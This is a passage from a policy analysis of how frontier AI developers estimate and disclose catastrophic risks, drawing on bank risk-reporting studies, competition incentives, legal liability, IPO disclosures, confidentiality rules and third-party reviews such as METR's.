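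The person who writes a company's safety reports can also be more worried than the company. Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said that AI companies aren't "being nearly careful enough". This doesn't mean the reports were misleading, and Mowshowitz thinks that one of them, for OpenAI's Astra model, was alarming to anyone who read it closely. Robinson's complaint was about the companies' culture, which a risk estimate is unlikely to capture.

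### Words or numbers

The main criticism of the developers' reports is that they express more confidence than the evidence allows. Jurkovic and colleagues make this criticism of the claims about misalignment, and the LessWrong post calls many of the arguments "hand-wavy". Mowshowitz goes further and writes that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then relies on "vibes", although he thinks this mostly leads to good decisions.

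Mowshowitz's best example is about biology. Graders estimated that experts would need 15 working days to reproduce certain results without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second biological threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but he can't tell what number, such as 30 or 60 days, would have changed the company's mind. Even a precise measurement is not much use to a regulator if the developer decides how to interpret it only after seeing the result.

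In July 2025, the nonprofits Future of Life Institute and SaferAI graded leading AI companies' plans for catastrophic risks. Anthropic ranked first in both assessments, with a C+ from the Future of Life Institute and 35 points out of 100 from SaferAI, according to Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025).

Developers have a reasonable case for using judgment, though. McCandlish says AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but it is hard to say exactly how much. METR found that much of the internal evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. If people with this much access are unsure how much research has sped up, a figure such as "0.3% chance of catastrophe" would look far more exact than it is.

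Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei also defends Anthropic's changes to its safety policy as necessary for flexibility. Fixed thresholds become outdated quickly when models improve this fast. The current policy instead calls for a "strong argument" about risk. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz replies that the company can change the policy's contents at any time, so everything depends on trust.

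Both sides are partly right, but the dispute over research speed supports giving numbers. Anthropic published an interval as well as a verdict, so a blogger could point out within days that about a third of the refitted results were above the threshold. Nobody could have objected so specifically to the word "low", and the objection made the disagreement clearer even though it wasn't resolved.

Developers could keep using words like "low" and "very low" if each had a defined probability range. A regulator might define "low" as a 0.1% to 1% chance per year and "very low" as anything below that, and let a developer choose two neighboring words if it isn't sure. For the August report, Anthropic could have answered "very low to low", since it thought the evidence might support either. The regulator could also ask for the lowest and highest ratings that a developer's own experts would defend, and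 for a test result that would raise the rating by one step.

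## Do competition and self-interest distort the estimates?

Banks tend to report lower risks when a high figure would cost them money, and several studies have measured the size of this effect. Nobody appears to have done a similar study of AI developers. Developers have many of the same reasons to give low estimates, but also some reasons to give alarming ones.

A company gains by understating a risk when

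cost avoided > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose an honest high estimate would delay a model's release and cost the developer $500 million. If the regulator has a 10% chance of detecting a false answer, the penalty must exceed $5 billion for lying to have a higher expected cost than honesty. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be far too low even if detection were certain.

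This reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker's work on crime. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) apply it to banks in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* and point out that timing also matters. A bank that understates its risk saves capital today, when it may badly need it, and pays any penalty later, when capital may be cheaper. An AI company racing its competitors could likewise accept a fine in two years in exchange for a release this month.

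Rivals make honesty more expensive. Suppose that during the delay, customers worth another $700 million switch permanently to a competitor. The honest developer now loses $1.2 billion, so the penalty must exceed $12 billion. The table shows what happens to developer A if the penalty is only $6 billion, which at 10% detection means an expected penalty of $600 million:

| | B answers honestly | B understates |
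|---|---|---|
| A answers honestly | −$500 million | −$1.2 billion |
| A understates | +$100 million | −$600 million |

A does better by understating its risk, no matter what B does, and the same is true for B. So both understate and lose $600 million each, whereas they would have lost only $500 million each if both had been honest. Without a rival, the $6 billion penalty would have been enough to keep A honest.

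The regulator could delay every comparable model whenever one developer gives a high estimate. No developer would then lose customers by being honest, but one that was behind could exaggerate its estimate to delay its rivals.

Larger penalties have a limited effect because a regulator can't take more from a company than it is worth. A developer whose model had caused a catastrophe might already be bankrupt when the regulator discovered the false estimate. On the other hand, the formula doesn't account for the people at AI companies who would rather tell the truth even when lying is profitable.

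Competition can also affect regulators. In a review of research on bank capital rules, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) note that national regulators weigh financial stability against the competitiveness of their own country's banks. A government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign ones may not look hard for faults in a reassuring estimate.

### Two banks, one borrower

The best evidence that incentives lower estimates comes from Germany. Under rules introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own estimates of each borrower's chance of default to calculate how much capital they needed. Supervisors approved the banks' models one group of loans at a time, so for several years two banks could lend to the same company while only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement.

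Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found that banks' risk estimates for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower when they counted toward capital requirements than when they didn't. Actual losses on the loans with the lower estimates were similar or higher. If banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

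The banks also charged similar or higher interest on these loans, which suggests that someone at the banks knew how risky they were. But when an existing loan moved into the new system, the bank's estimate for it did not change significantly, so the banks don't seem to have lowered their estimates for loans they already held. The bias was worst for loans made after the reform. Estimates for loans made in the first year after it fell short of actual 2009 default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before.

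The German study is therefore strong evidence that the incentive lowered the estimates, but much weaker evidence that anyone set out to deceive. A bank could have kept the models that gave convenient answers and fixed the others without meaning to deceive anyone. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a stake in it. They still think the most natural explanation is that banks used their discretion to reduce their capital requirements. One reason is that the mismatch was larger where the rules gave banks more discretion.

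The interest rates suggest a useful check for AI, which is to compare a developer's risk estimates with the figures it needs to get right for its own purposes, such as how much insurance to buy or how many security staff to keep on call. If a developer tells the regulator that theft of its model is very unlikely but plans its security budget around an attempt every month, the regulator should ask why.

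In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and each estimates the borrower's chance of default. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, studied 15 banks and almost 15,000 such loans between 2010 and 2013. When a bank's capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower relative to those of the other banks. That is about a tenth of the typical estimate, which was 0.7%.

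Plosser and Santos test several innocent explanations for the link between low capital and low risk estimates. Banks with little capital might be less cautious, but the link also appears when the authors compare the same bank at different times. They argue that unskilled banks would err in both directions, whereas these errors leaned toward low risk. Banks might also join only the loans they feel good about, but the link was at least as strong among the banks that arranged the loans, which had other reasons to take part. It was stronger for loans to private companies than for loans to public ones, about which outsiders know more.

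This is fairly good evidence of a motive, but the study compares banks' estimates with each other and not with actual defaults, so a low estimate could have been the right one. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found that nine large US banks gave very different default estimates for the same loans, but only a few were systematically high or low. Much of the disagreement is therefore probably noise. A regulator who receives one unusually low estimate from an AI developer shouldn't assume that the company is gaming the exercise, though five years of low estimates would be more suspicious.

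### Breaches and changing models

Begley and colleagues could check banks' risk estimates against the losses that followed, using 497 quarterly observations from 16 large banks between 2002 and 2013. Banks report a "value-at-risk" for their trading desks. At the 99% level, this is the loss they should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a well-calibrated bank should exceed its value-at-risk about 0.63 times per quarter on average.

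The average number of breaches was 0.09 before 2007, 1.52 during the crisis years of 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterward. The banks were too cautious in calm years and far too optimistic during the crisis, and these errors offset each other in the overall average of 0.54, which looks excellent. A bank whose equity capital fell by one standard deviation had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, about twice the overall average. The study compares banks within the same quarter, so a general market crash can't explain this increase.

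Begley and colleagues test whether the banks that lost capital simply had worse models, which failed in the crisis. They use a rule that increased capital requirements and scrutiny for banks with five or more breaches in a year. A bank with four breaches had a strong reason to avoid another, while a bank with five had already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as those just below it. Their models were probably not five times as bad, so the difference looks like a response to the incentive. We can't tell from this whether a manager ordered a lower figure or a risk team chose a convenient assumption.

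Banks just below the line had the opposite incentive, to report cautiously. A regulator can get more honest answers by penalizing estimates that turn out to be wrong instead of estimates that are high. This is much harder with AI catastrophes, because a developer's 99th percentile for annual harm could be tested only once a year, while a trading desk tests its estimate about 250 times.

The study that most resembles an AI stress test has the weakest evidence about intent. Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, looked at 50 banks that took part in both the 2014 and 2016 European stress tests. They used the published results to reconstruct how each bank turned a recession into loan losses. They then applied each year's reconstructed models to both tests and got these total losses:

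| Models | Scenario and loans of the 2014 test | Scenario and loans of the 2016 test |
|---|---|---|
| From 2014 | €254 billion | €237 billion |
| From 2016 | €387 billion | €179 billion |

In each test, the models the banks used produced lower loss estimates than the other set of models would have. The banks that the new scenario would have hurt most also tended to change their models in the ways that lowered their estimated losses most. After adjustment for changes in the riskiness of the loans, the reduction in losses from the new models averaged 1.7% of a bank's core capital, and 15% for the ten banks that gained most.

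The published figures already included any corrections from supervisors, so Niepmann and Stebunovs can't separate the banks' own changes from the results of negotiation. The 2016 models also predicted real losses slightly better overall, which would be odd if they were designed mainly to mislead. Some of the gap may also come from the reconstruction, because a fitted model is usually less reliable on a scenario it wasn't fitted to.

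Still, the table suggests an easy safeguard for AI. When a developer changes how it estimates risk, the regulator could ask it to run last year's method on this year's scenario as well. If the new method cuts the estimate by half, the developer would have to explain why, though it might have a good reason.

None of these studies caught a particular person lying, but intent matters mainly when a regulator wants to punish someone. It matters less for deciding how much to trust an estimate, since a 25% bias is just as misleading when nobody intended it.

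The bias is probably not the same size for AI developers as it is for banks. Developers have much more discretion, because their estimates can't be checked against default records. But a high estimate doesn't yet automatically penalize an AI developer, as a high default estimate does a bank. The bank studies suggest that estimates are most honest before high ones are penalized, and that developers' estimates could get worse once regulators start to rely on them.

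### When a threshold rewards a low answer

Suppose a regulator lets companies release models only if the estimated annual risk of a catastrophe is below 1%. Koessler and colleagues see an advantage in setting such a limit in advance, because a company then can't see its estimate first and decide afterward that this much risk is acceptable. But the limit also gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate. Risk estimates involve so much uncertainty and judgment that a company can often reach the result it wants, "with an added veneer of plausibility".

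The temptation is probably greatest near the limit. A developer that believes the risk is 1.2% could cut its estimate by the necessary sixth by changing one assumption about how many attackers there are. A developer that believes the risk is 10% would have to cut its estimate by nine tenths, which an examiner would be more likely to notice. A regulator might therefore see several estimates of 0.8% or 0.9% and very few of 1.1%. With hundreds of firms, this pattern would be a warning sign, but with five it could easily be chance.

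Koessler and colleagues advise relying mainly on capability limits. Doing so would reduce this pressure but not remove it, because a company that gives a low risk estimate for a capability can argue for a higher limit on it.

They also identify a problem that can arise even if every developer answers honestly. Regulators often want to know how much a model adds to an existing risk, so they have to decide what to compare it with. Suppose the annual chance of a certain attack is 1% without any advanced AI and 3% if at least one of five similar models is available. Each of the five companies can truthfully report that its own model adds nothing, because without it attackers would use one of the other four. The companies' reports would then leave out the two percentage points of risk that the models add together.

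Koessler and colleagues worry that each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do the same. The regulator could avoid this by specifying the baseline in the scenario. It might ask for the risk compared with a world where no company has released such a model, then ask separately how much the developer's own release changes the risk.

### Reasons to sound alarmed

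In September 2026, the Associated Press examined what AI companies might gain from warning that their technology is dangerous. The Los Angeles Times ran the story as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. The chief executives of both companies had recently called for regulation and for independent tests before release.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, thinks the warnings are meant to appeal to investors before the companies go public. A company that looks cautious seems like a safer investment, and Rolfes expects the leading companies to use safety as a "moat" that keeps smaller competitors out. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks that talk about human extinction distracts from existing problems such as the use of AI in war.

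The companies might also want to shape the rules. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing center, pointed out that they planned to set their own audit criteria and choose their own evaluators, and weren't asking for more oversight from that center. He now works for an organization that evaluates AI models, so he isn't neutral either. Anthropic told the AP that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

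A costly rule can help a large company if it hurts smaller competitors more. If every developer had to spend $100 million a year on safety audits, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.5% of it, while a startup with $200 million would spend half and might have to give up. A large company could therefore benefit from giving an alarming estimate that leads to such a rule. This motive is weaker under laws like California's, which exempt smaller developers from most of the duties.

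These motives don't show that the warnings are exaggerated. People can profit from saying something they believe, and the AP story doesn't identify an inflated estimate. Alarm can also hurt a company by frightening customers and inviting rules it doesn't want. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who is very worried about AI, suspects instead that the companies' talk is a way to dissipate the political will to act. On that view, a company could warn loudly about AI and still hope for little political action.

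Together, these incentives suggest that a company will often describe AI in general as dangerous and its own current models as safe. The gap between executives' warnings and their companies' "low" ratings fits this pattern, but it could also have an innocent explanation, which is that the warnings are about future models and other companies. A regulator can't correct for self-interest by adding, say, 25% to every estimate, because self-interest may push some estimates up.

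Exaggeration is also harder to punish than understatement. If a company predicts a disaster that never comes, it can credit its own safeguards.

### Bias without lying

A company's estimates can be too low even if everyone who works on them is honest. Suppose the true expected damage from an attack is $10 billion, and honest errors give estimates of $5 billion and $20 billion equally often. Managers find $20 billion surprising, so they ask staff to check it, and the staff correct it to $10 billion. Nobody checks the $5 billion estimates. The final figures are then $5 billion half the time and $10 billion the other half, so they average $7.5 billion and are never too high. The company could avoid this if it decided, before seeing an estimate, how carefully to check it.

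People who work at an AI company may also be unusually optimistic about it, partly because the most worried people leave. According to the AP, the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon quit in September 2026 and called for a pause in development, and Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over similar concerns. If nine people on a team put a risk at 1% and the tenth puts it at 20%, the average is 2.9%. It falls to 1% when the tenth resigns, although nobody has learned anything new about the risk. The person who left could have been wrong. A regulator could also ask recent leavers for their estimates. They know the company and no longer depend on it for a salary, though they may own shares or have a grievance.

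Companies can also leave a risk out of the calculation. *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Maynard, 2026) compares safety documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. It identifies four filters that help determine which risks companies include in their frameworks: whether they can measure the risk, how severe it is, whether anyone can audit it, and how much managing it would weaken their competitive position.

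His main example is persuasion, or using AI models to change people's beliefs. OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, treated persuasion as one of four main risks, with its own scale from low to critical. The company dropped persuasion in April 2025, when it limited the framework to harms such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In May 2026, it included a similar risk, "harmful manipulation", in its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers OpenAI's legal duties.

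Maynard finds little evidence that the risk itself had suddenly grown. More likely, the regulators had started to influence the list. This doesn't show that OpenAI dropped persuasion for competitive reasons. The company said at the time that such risks didn't fit a framework for severe harms, and it continued to handle them through its usage policies and misuse investigations. But the example shows how a total can look low because it leaves out some risks. If a developer estimates 0.2% for cyberattacks and 0.3% for biological weapons but doesn't assess manipulation, a reader who adds up the figures is treating the risk from manipulation as zero. The regulator should require an entry for every risk on a common list, even if the entry is "we don't know".

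Developers may also copy each other. Plosser and Santos warn that if supervisors compare banks formally, a bank may report what it expects the others to report instead of what it believes. An AI company that privately thinks a risk is 5% might report 1.5% to avoid standing out if its competitors have all published 1%. The next company then has one more low figure to copy. Asking everyone to submit on the same day, before they see each other's answers, would help in the first year, but after that the companies would know roughly what the others say.

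### Changing the incentives

The condition at the start of this section has three parts, and a regulator can try to change any of them. Reducing the cost of an honest answer may be the easiest. If a high estimate led to $50 million of extra monitoring instead of a $500 million delay, the penalty needed with a 10% chance of detection would fall from $5 billion to $500 million. In a paper on bank trading risk, Sizova models a regulator that chooses capital requirements and penalties together so that banks report truthfully. An AI regulator would similarly have to set the consequences of high answers and false answers together.

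The regulator could go further and promise not to use the answers for any immediate decision. The German study supports this idea, because only the estimates that affected capital were biased downward. But developers may not believe the promise. Plosser and Santos argue that even banks in a trial period have a reason to choose flattering models, since the results will count later. The regulator would also have to act if it learned that a developer expected a catastrophe next month. A more credible promise might be that, for a year, no estimate will lead to a fine or a delay, with a written exception for imminent danger.

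A regulator could also ask each developer about the whole industry as well as itself. Suppose four developers each put the annual risk from their own models at 0.1%, and the risk from the average competitor at 1%. These answers can't all be right, since the four companies are each other's competitors. At least one developer must be too optimistic about its own models or too pessimistic about the others'. The main problem is that the regulator wouldn't know which. Developers know much less about other companies' models than about their own, and they can benefit from making their competitors look dangerous. It would be safer to ask about the industry as a whole than about named rivals.

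Regulators could also require a senior executive to sign a statement that the estimate is the company's best and that no higher internal estimate has been left out. The executive would then risk a personal penalty for a lie that mostly benefits shareholders. This should discourage crude deception, such as keeping one set of figures for the board and another for the government. But an executive can honestly sign a biased estimate, and personal liability gives them a reason not to ask too many questions about how staff produced it. Lawyers might also replace a clear number with a range so wide that nobody could call it false.

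Whistleblower protection increases the chance of detecting a false estimate. If it raised that chance from 10% to 50%, the penalty needed in the first example would fall from $5 billion to $1 billion, or from $12 billion to $2.4 billion with a competitor. Protection could make a big difference because employees see things that an examiner who visits for three weeks would miss. However, employees can only report a false estimate if they know it is false. In the German banks, it seems quite possible that nobody changed a number dishonestly, so there may have been little to report. Protection from dismissal also doesn't help an employee whose shares would lose value if the report became public.

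Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in more assessors, including outsiders, and having each estimate only one step. For biological weapons, separate people might assess how much a model helps an attacker come up with an idea, acquire the material, produce more of it, prepare it for use and release it. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily steer the final figure toward a threshold. But errors from shared optimism still compound. If each of five assessors gives a probability that is 20% too low, the product is 67% too low. The company may also choose the steps and the assessors, so the method would work well only if the regulator controlled those choices.

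Some evidence supports closer supervision. *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test* (Kok, Müller and colleagues, 2023) found that banks in the 2016 European test later reduced their credit risk compared with banks that didn't take part, especially if supervisors had questioned them more intensively. A World Bank article on the study reports that the reduction was 5.6 percentage points larger for the more heavily questioned half. Higher capital charges and publicity did not have a similar effect.

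This is encouraging for a regulator with good examiners and few legal powers. But the study measured credit risk by the risk weights banks gave their assets, which many banks calculate partly with their own models. Some of the improvement could therefore be another change in the banks' estimates rather than a fall in risk. Scrutiny also worked only in banks that already had a strong culture of risk management, so it may have the least effect on companies with a weak one, which need it most.

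## How do secrecy and disclosure rules affect the estimates?

Secrecy affects a severe-case estimate both when the developer decides what to tell the regulator and when the regulator decides what to publish. A developer will probably be more candid if its answer stays confidential and can't be used in court. But outsiders can only check published information, so the quality of a completely secret exercise would depend on the officials who run it.

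Trade secrets are an obvious reason for a developer to keep its answer short. A good forecast of when a model could carry out the cloud attack depends on the size of the next training run and on unpublished test scores, which competitors would want. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests dividing the information. Only governments would receive details of training runs and model design. Governments, independent experts and other developers that submit reports would receive information on risk assessments, near misses and safeguards. The paper acknowledges that these categories overlap. A forecast such as "We expect to reach this risk tier in March" is a safety warning, but it also reveals to competitors when the next model will be ready.

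An honest account of how a developer's safeguards could fail would also help attackers, and a regulator that collected one from every company would be an attractive target for hackers. Examiners could reduce this danger by reading the most sensitive parts at the developer's offices and taking away only the estimate and a short note on the reasoning.

Some evidence may also be classified. In 2024, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons began testing Anthropic's Claude models in a top-secret environment. A developer might know the general result of such a test but not be allowed to share it with a European regulator. The EU's Code of Practice allows for this by requiring developers to send the AI Office unredacted Model Reports unless national security law requires redactions. A regulator could ask developers to mark any estimate that leaves out classified evidence, so that it doesn't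 take the missing evidence as a sign of low risk.

### An estimate in court

Suppose a developer estimates a 0.5% annual chance that its model contributes to an attack costing $20 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year. Its engineers propose a filter that would cost $30 million a year and halve the chance of an attack, reducing expected harm by $50 million a year. The company decides against the filter, and the attack happens.

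US courts often judge negligence by asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. The developer's own estimate gives the victims' lawyers almost everything they need. Without it, they would have to hire experts to produce the figures, and the company could dispute each one.

An estimate that a company writes for a regulator can damage the company's reputation if it is published. In 1973 Ford prepared an analysis for US safety officials of fires caused by fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. It compared $137 million in costs, at $11 per vehicle, with $49.5 million in benefits, counting each death at $200,000. The magazine *Mother Jones* published the analysis in 1977 in a story about the Ford Pinto, and it became a famous example of corporate callousness. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz pointed out in 1991 that the analysis covered all American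 cars rather than the Pinto, and that the value per death came from the regulator, but his corrections did little to repair Ford's reputation. An AI company's lawyers could reasonably advise against putting a death toll in writing.

Avoiding estimates has legal risks too, because a jury might consider a company careless if it never studied an obvious danger. The company could instead have its lawyers commission the estimate, which may let it claim attorney-client privilege. But it might then refuse to show the estimate to a regulator, for fear of losing that privilege in later lawsuits.

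A conditional estimate is probably less risky for a company to write down than a probability. The statement "If this attack happens, it could cost $90 billion" doesn't show that the company expected the attack or had a cheap way to prevent it. A regulator worried about evasive answers could therefore ask for conditional estimates first.

### An estimate and a share offering

A company that sells shares to the public has investors as another audience for its risk estimates. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 18 that its registration had taken effect and that it had priced 980 million shares at $83 each. Trading began the next day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026), and the sale raised $81.3 billion. OpenAI has not yet gone public. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) reported in September that it was delaying its offering,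 in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*. By the time Anthropic set its price, OpenAI had filed to go public and was considering a 2027 listing, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*.

Investors can sue if a prospectus contains a material false statement or is misleading because it leaves out a fact. The company has almost no defense, even if the mistake was innocent. If the shares fell from $83 to $60 after such an error came to light, buyers of all 980 million shares could claim about $22.5 billion, though Anthropic could reduce this by showing that something else caused part of the fall. California's $1 million penalty is much smaller, so a developer's lawyers will probably worry more about shareholder lawsuits than about the state's penalty.

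US courts judge whether an uncertain event is material to investors by weighing its probability against its size. A 1% chance of an event that wipes out a trillion-dollar company is an expected loss of $10 billion to its shareholders. If the company gave that probability to a regulator in confidence but called the event remote in its prospectus, the contradiction could be very expensive. The usual legal protection for honest forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings.

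In September, State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) described the dilemma Anthropic faced in writing its prospectus. A frank prospectus would give opponents a formal admission that the product may be catastrophically dangerous, while a mild one would conflict with public statements by Anthropic's own head of alignment science. The article predicted that the company would present catastrophe as business risks such as lawsuits and regulation.

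Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. They acknowledge that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but they typically end by describing the harm to Anthropic's business. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that they also cover lawsuits over harm caused by its models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

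A prospectus describes risks to investors' money, so it is a poor substitute for an estimate of harm to everyone else. An attack that cost hospitals $50 billion might hardly matter to Anthropic's shareholders if it cost the company nothing. Still, securities law can sometimes make a company disclose information that a safety policy doesn't, as when Anthropic updated its filing to say that it had met its threshold for faster AI research.

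A regulator shouldn't expect a listed company to tell it one thing and investors another. The company may make the two accounts consistent by keeping both vague. A law could reduce the temptation to be vague by barring plaintiffs from using the confidential answer as evidence, while still letting them use the underlying test results and incident logs. This would protect some companies that deserve to lose in court, but it might be worthwhile if the answers became much franker.

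### What the regulator must keep secret

California and the EU both protect what developers send to officials, but US bank supervision has more developed rules:

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | US bank supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials receive | Summaries of risks from internal use | Model Reports, normally without redactions | Nearly anything examiners request |
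| What the public receives | Frameworks and summaries, with redactions | Summaries of reports, where needed to manage the risk | Stress test results by name, but not examiners' findings |
| Main protection | Internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets and source code | Examiners' findings belong to the regulator, and banks can't publish them without permission |
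| Main gap | A plaintiff can ask the developer for its own copy | The Commission may have to release a document if the public interest is strong enough | Papers that a bank writes for its own business get less protection |

US law also lets a bank give its supervisor a legally privileged document without losing the privilege against anyone else. A similar rule for AI would be useful because a developer could then hand over its lawyers' analysis of a catastrophe without making it available to future plaintiffs.

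In California, a developer may redact its public documents only as far as necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law (Kilpatrick Townsend, 2025). It must describe the kind of information it removed, justify the removal, and keep the full version for five years. The retention rule may matter most, because if a developer redacted a high estimate in 2026 and a disaster followed in 2029, investigators could find out what the company had known.

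Martinez notes that a developer may hold other companies' secrets under non-disclosure agreements. These agreements usually allow disclosures that the law requires, but SB 53 leaves some disclosures to the developer's discretion, and those may not qualify. A developer might therefore leave out a weakness in a cloud supplier's security that accounts for most of the risk in the scenario.

According to Goodwin, state officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the state must also publish anonymized annual reports on these incidents (Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*). Removing a company's name won't hide much when only a handful of companies could have had the incident. For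 example, most readers would recognize "a developer whose model breached an AI platform" as OpenAI.

### Pooling rivals' forecasts

Developers might benefit from seeing each other's estimates. TheWrap reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has questioned whether his company and Anthropic fully understand each other's safety practices. But competition law limits what developers can tell each other directly. They can usually discuss published test results or agree on how to define a dangerous capability. Forecasts are riskier to exchange because they can reveal future products. Under US and EU law, sharing such plans can be illegal even if the companies never agree to act on them. Agreeing to delay their models together would be riskier still.

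The companies can reduce the legal risk if each one answers a regulator or another trusted intermediary separately and sees only the combined result. US antitrust agencies once gave health care companies a rule of thumb for surveys of prices and wages, which other industries also used. An outside party had to run the survey, the data had to be at least three months old, and each published figure had to combine data from at least five companies, none of which could account for more than 25% of it. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023. A survey of three AI developers' forecasts would not have qualified anyway, because it would include too few companies and cover the future rather than data at least three months old.

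The invented cloud example shows how little a combined result may hide. Developers A, B and C gave 95th percentiles of $15 billion, $20 billion and $90 billion. If the intermediary publishes the average, A can multiply it by three and subtract its own answer to get the sum of its rivals' answers. Other statistics reveal different things:

| Published figure | What A learns | What B learns | What C learns |
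|---|---|---|---|
| Average: $41.7 billion | B and C add up to $110 billion | A and C add up to $105 billion | A and B add up to $35 billion |
| Median: $20 billion | One rival said $20 billion, the other at least that | One rival is below it and one above | One rival said $20 billion, the other at most that |
| Range: $15–90 billion | One rival said $90 billion, the other $15–90 billion | Its rivals said $15 billion and $90 billion | One rival said $15 billion, the other $15–90 billion |

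C learns from the average that neither rival can have answered more than $35 billion. The range gives B both rivals' exact answers, although B can't be sure who gave which. If a former employee or a safety report reveals one of the answers, the average reveals the other. In general, with n developers, each can calculate its rivals' average as

(n × published average − own answer) ÷ (n − 1)

Comparing two rounds can reveal even more. If a fourth developer joins next year, the other three repeat their answers, and the average falls from $41.7 billion to $35 billion, readers can calculate that the newcomer answered $15 billion.

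A regulator publishing the average of three developers' estimates could add random noise to hide the individual answers, but the noise would have to be large. If answers can range from zero to $100 billion, one developer can move the average by about $33 billion, so noise large enough to hide its answer would also hide most of what the regulator wanted to publish. Broad bands, such as "all three answers lie between $10 billion and $100 billion", seem more practical. The regulator should still keep the individual answers so that it can ask a developer why its estimate is so high.

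Even a perfectly anonymous forecast could do harm, because a developer that learns its rivals expect to reach a capability in six months may speed up to avoid falling behind. The intermediary could therefore share estimates of damage and safeguard failures with the developers, but give forecast dates only to the government.

METR acted as a kind of intermediary in its pilot assessment of four developers. It reported that, except where it noted otherwise, redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies. However, METR relies on them for the access it needs for its work. An intermediary with legal powers would depend less on the companies' goodwill.

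### What readers lose to redactions

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much the terms of access matter:

| Work by METR in 2026 | What Anthropic could withhold or remove | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the February report on automated research | Passages in its own public report | METR saw five passages that the public couldn't |
| October review of misalignment risk | Anything in the review, or the whole review | No redactions, and only minor changes after feedback |
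| November work on the pace of AI research | Any non-public information | Redactions removed some key findings |

In the October case, Jurkovic and colleagues could publish their criticisms even though Anthropic had the right to veto the review. A company that allows a critical review to be published deserves some credit, but readers can't tell how the veto right affected what the reviewers wrote.

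The November redactions did more damage. Scripps News reports that they limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates of the speed-up. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow AI research down. Readers learned that progress had roughly doubled in pace, but they didn't get much of the evidence about whether it would accelerate further.

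How much bottlenecks limit progress matters a lot for a tail estimate. A risk tier that was 24 months away at the old pace is 12 months away if bottlenecks hold progress to twice that pace, but nine months away if the pace doubles again after six months. A regulator who had read the section on bottlenecks could choose between these cases more sensibly, but the public can't check the choice.

METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing information. This is a good minimum standard for any published severe-case estimate. The regulator could go further and have an independent reader state whether the removed evidence makes the risk look higher or lower. That would reveal a little about the evidence, but far less than publishing it would.

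Anthropic has since agreed to looser terms. Six METR employees now have access broadly comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without prior approval, and redactions may cover only areas such as customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture. However, a company could bring more of its risk analysis under the exception for privileged information by involving lawyers. The November work began well before this arrangement and was separate from it, so it doesn't test the new terms.

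### Should the regulator publish its test?

The regulator also keeps secrets, including the model it uses to check the developers' answers. Banks have fought over similar secrecy for years. According to a 2024 lawsuit, the Federal Reserve's opaque stress test models produced volatile and sometimes unjust results (Hintze, 2026). That December, the Fed promised to make the test more transparent.

The Federal Reserve Board's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) sets out a plan to publish full documentation of the Fed's models every year and to ask for comments on each year's scenarios before using them. The Fed would also ask for comments on any material change to the models. It also asked whether it should write the models into its regulations, which would make them very predictable and very slow to change.

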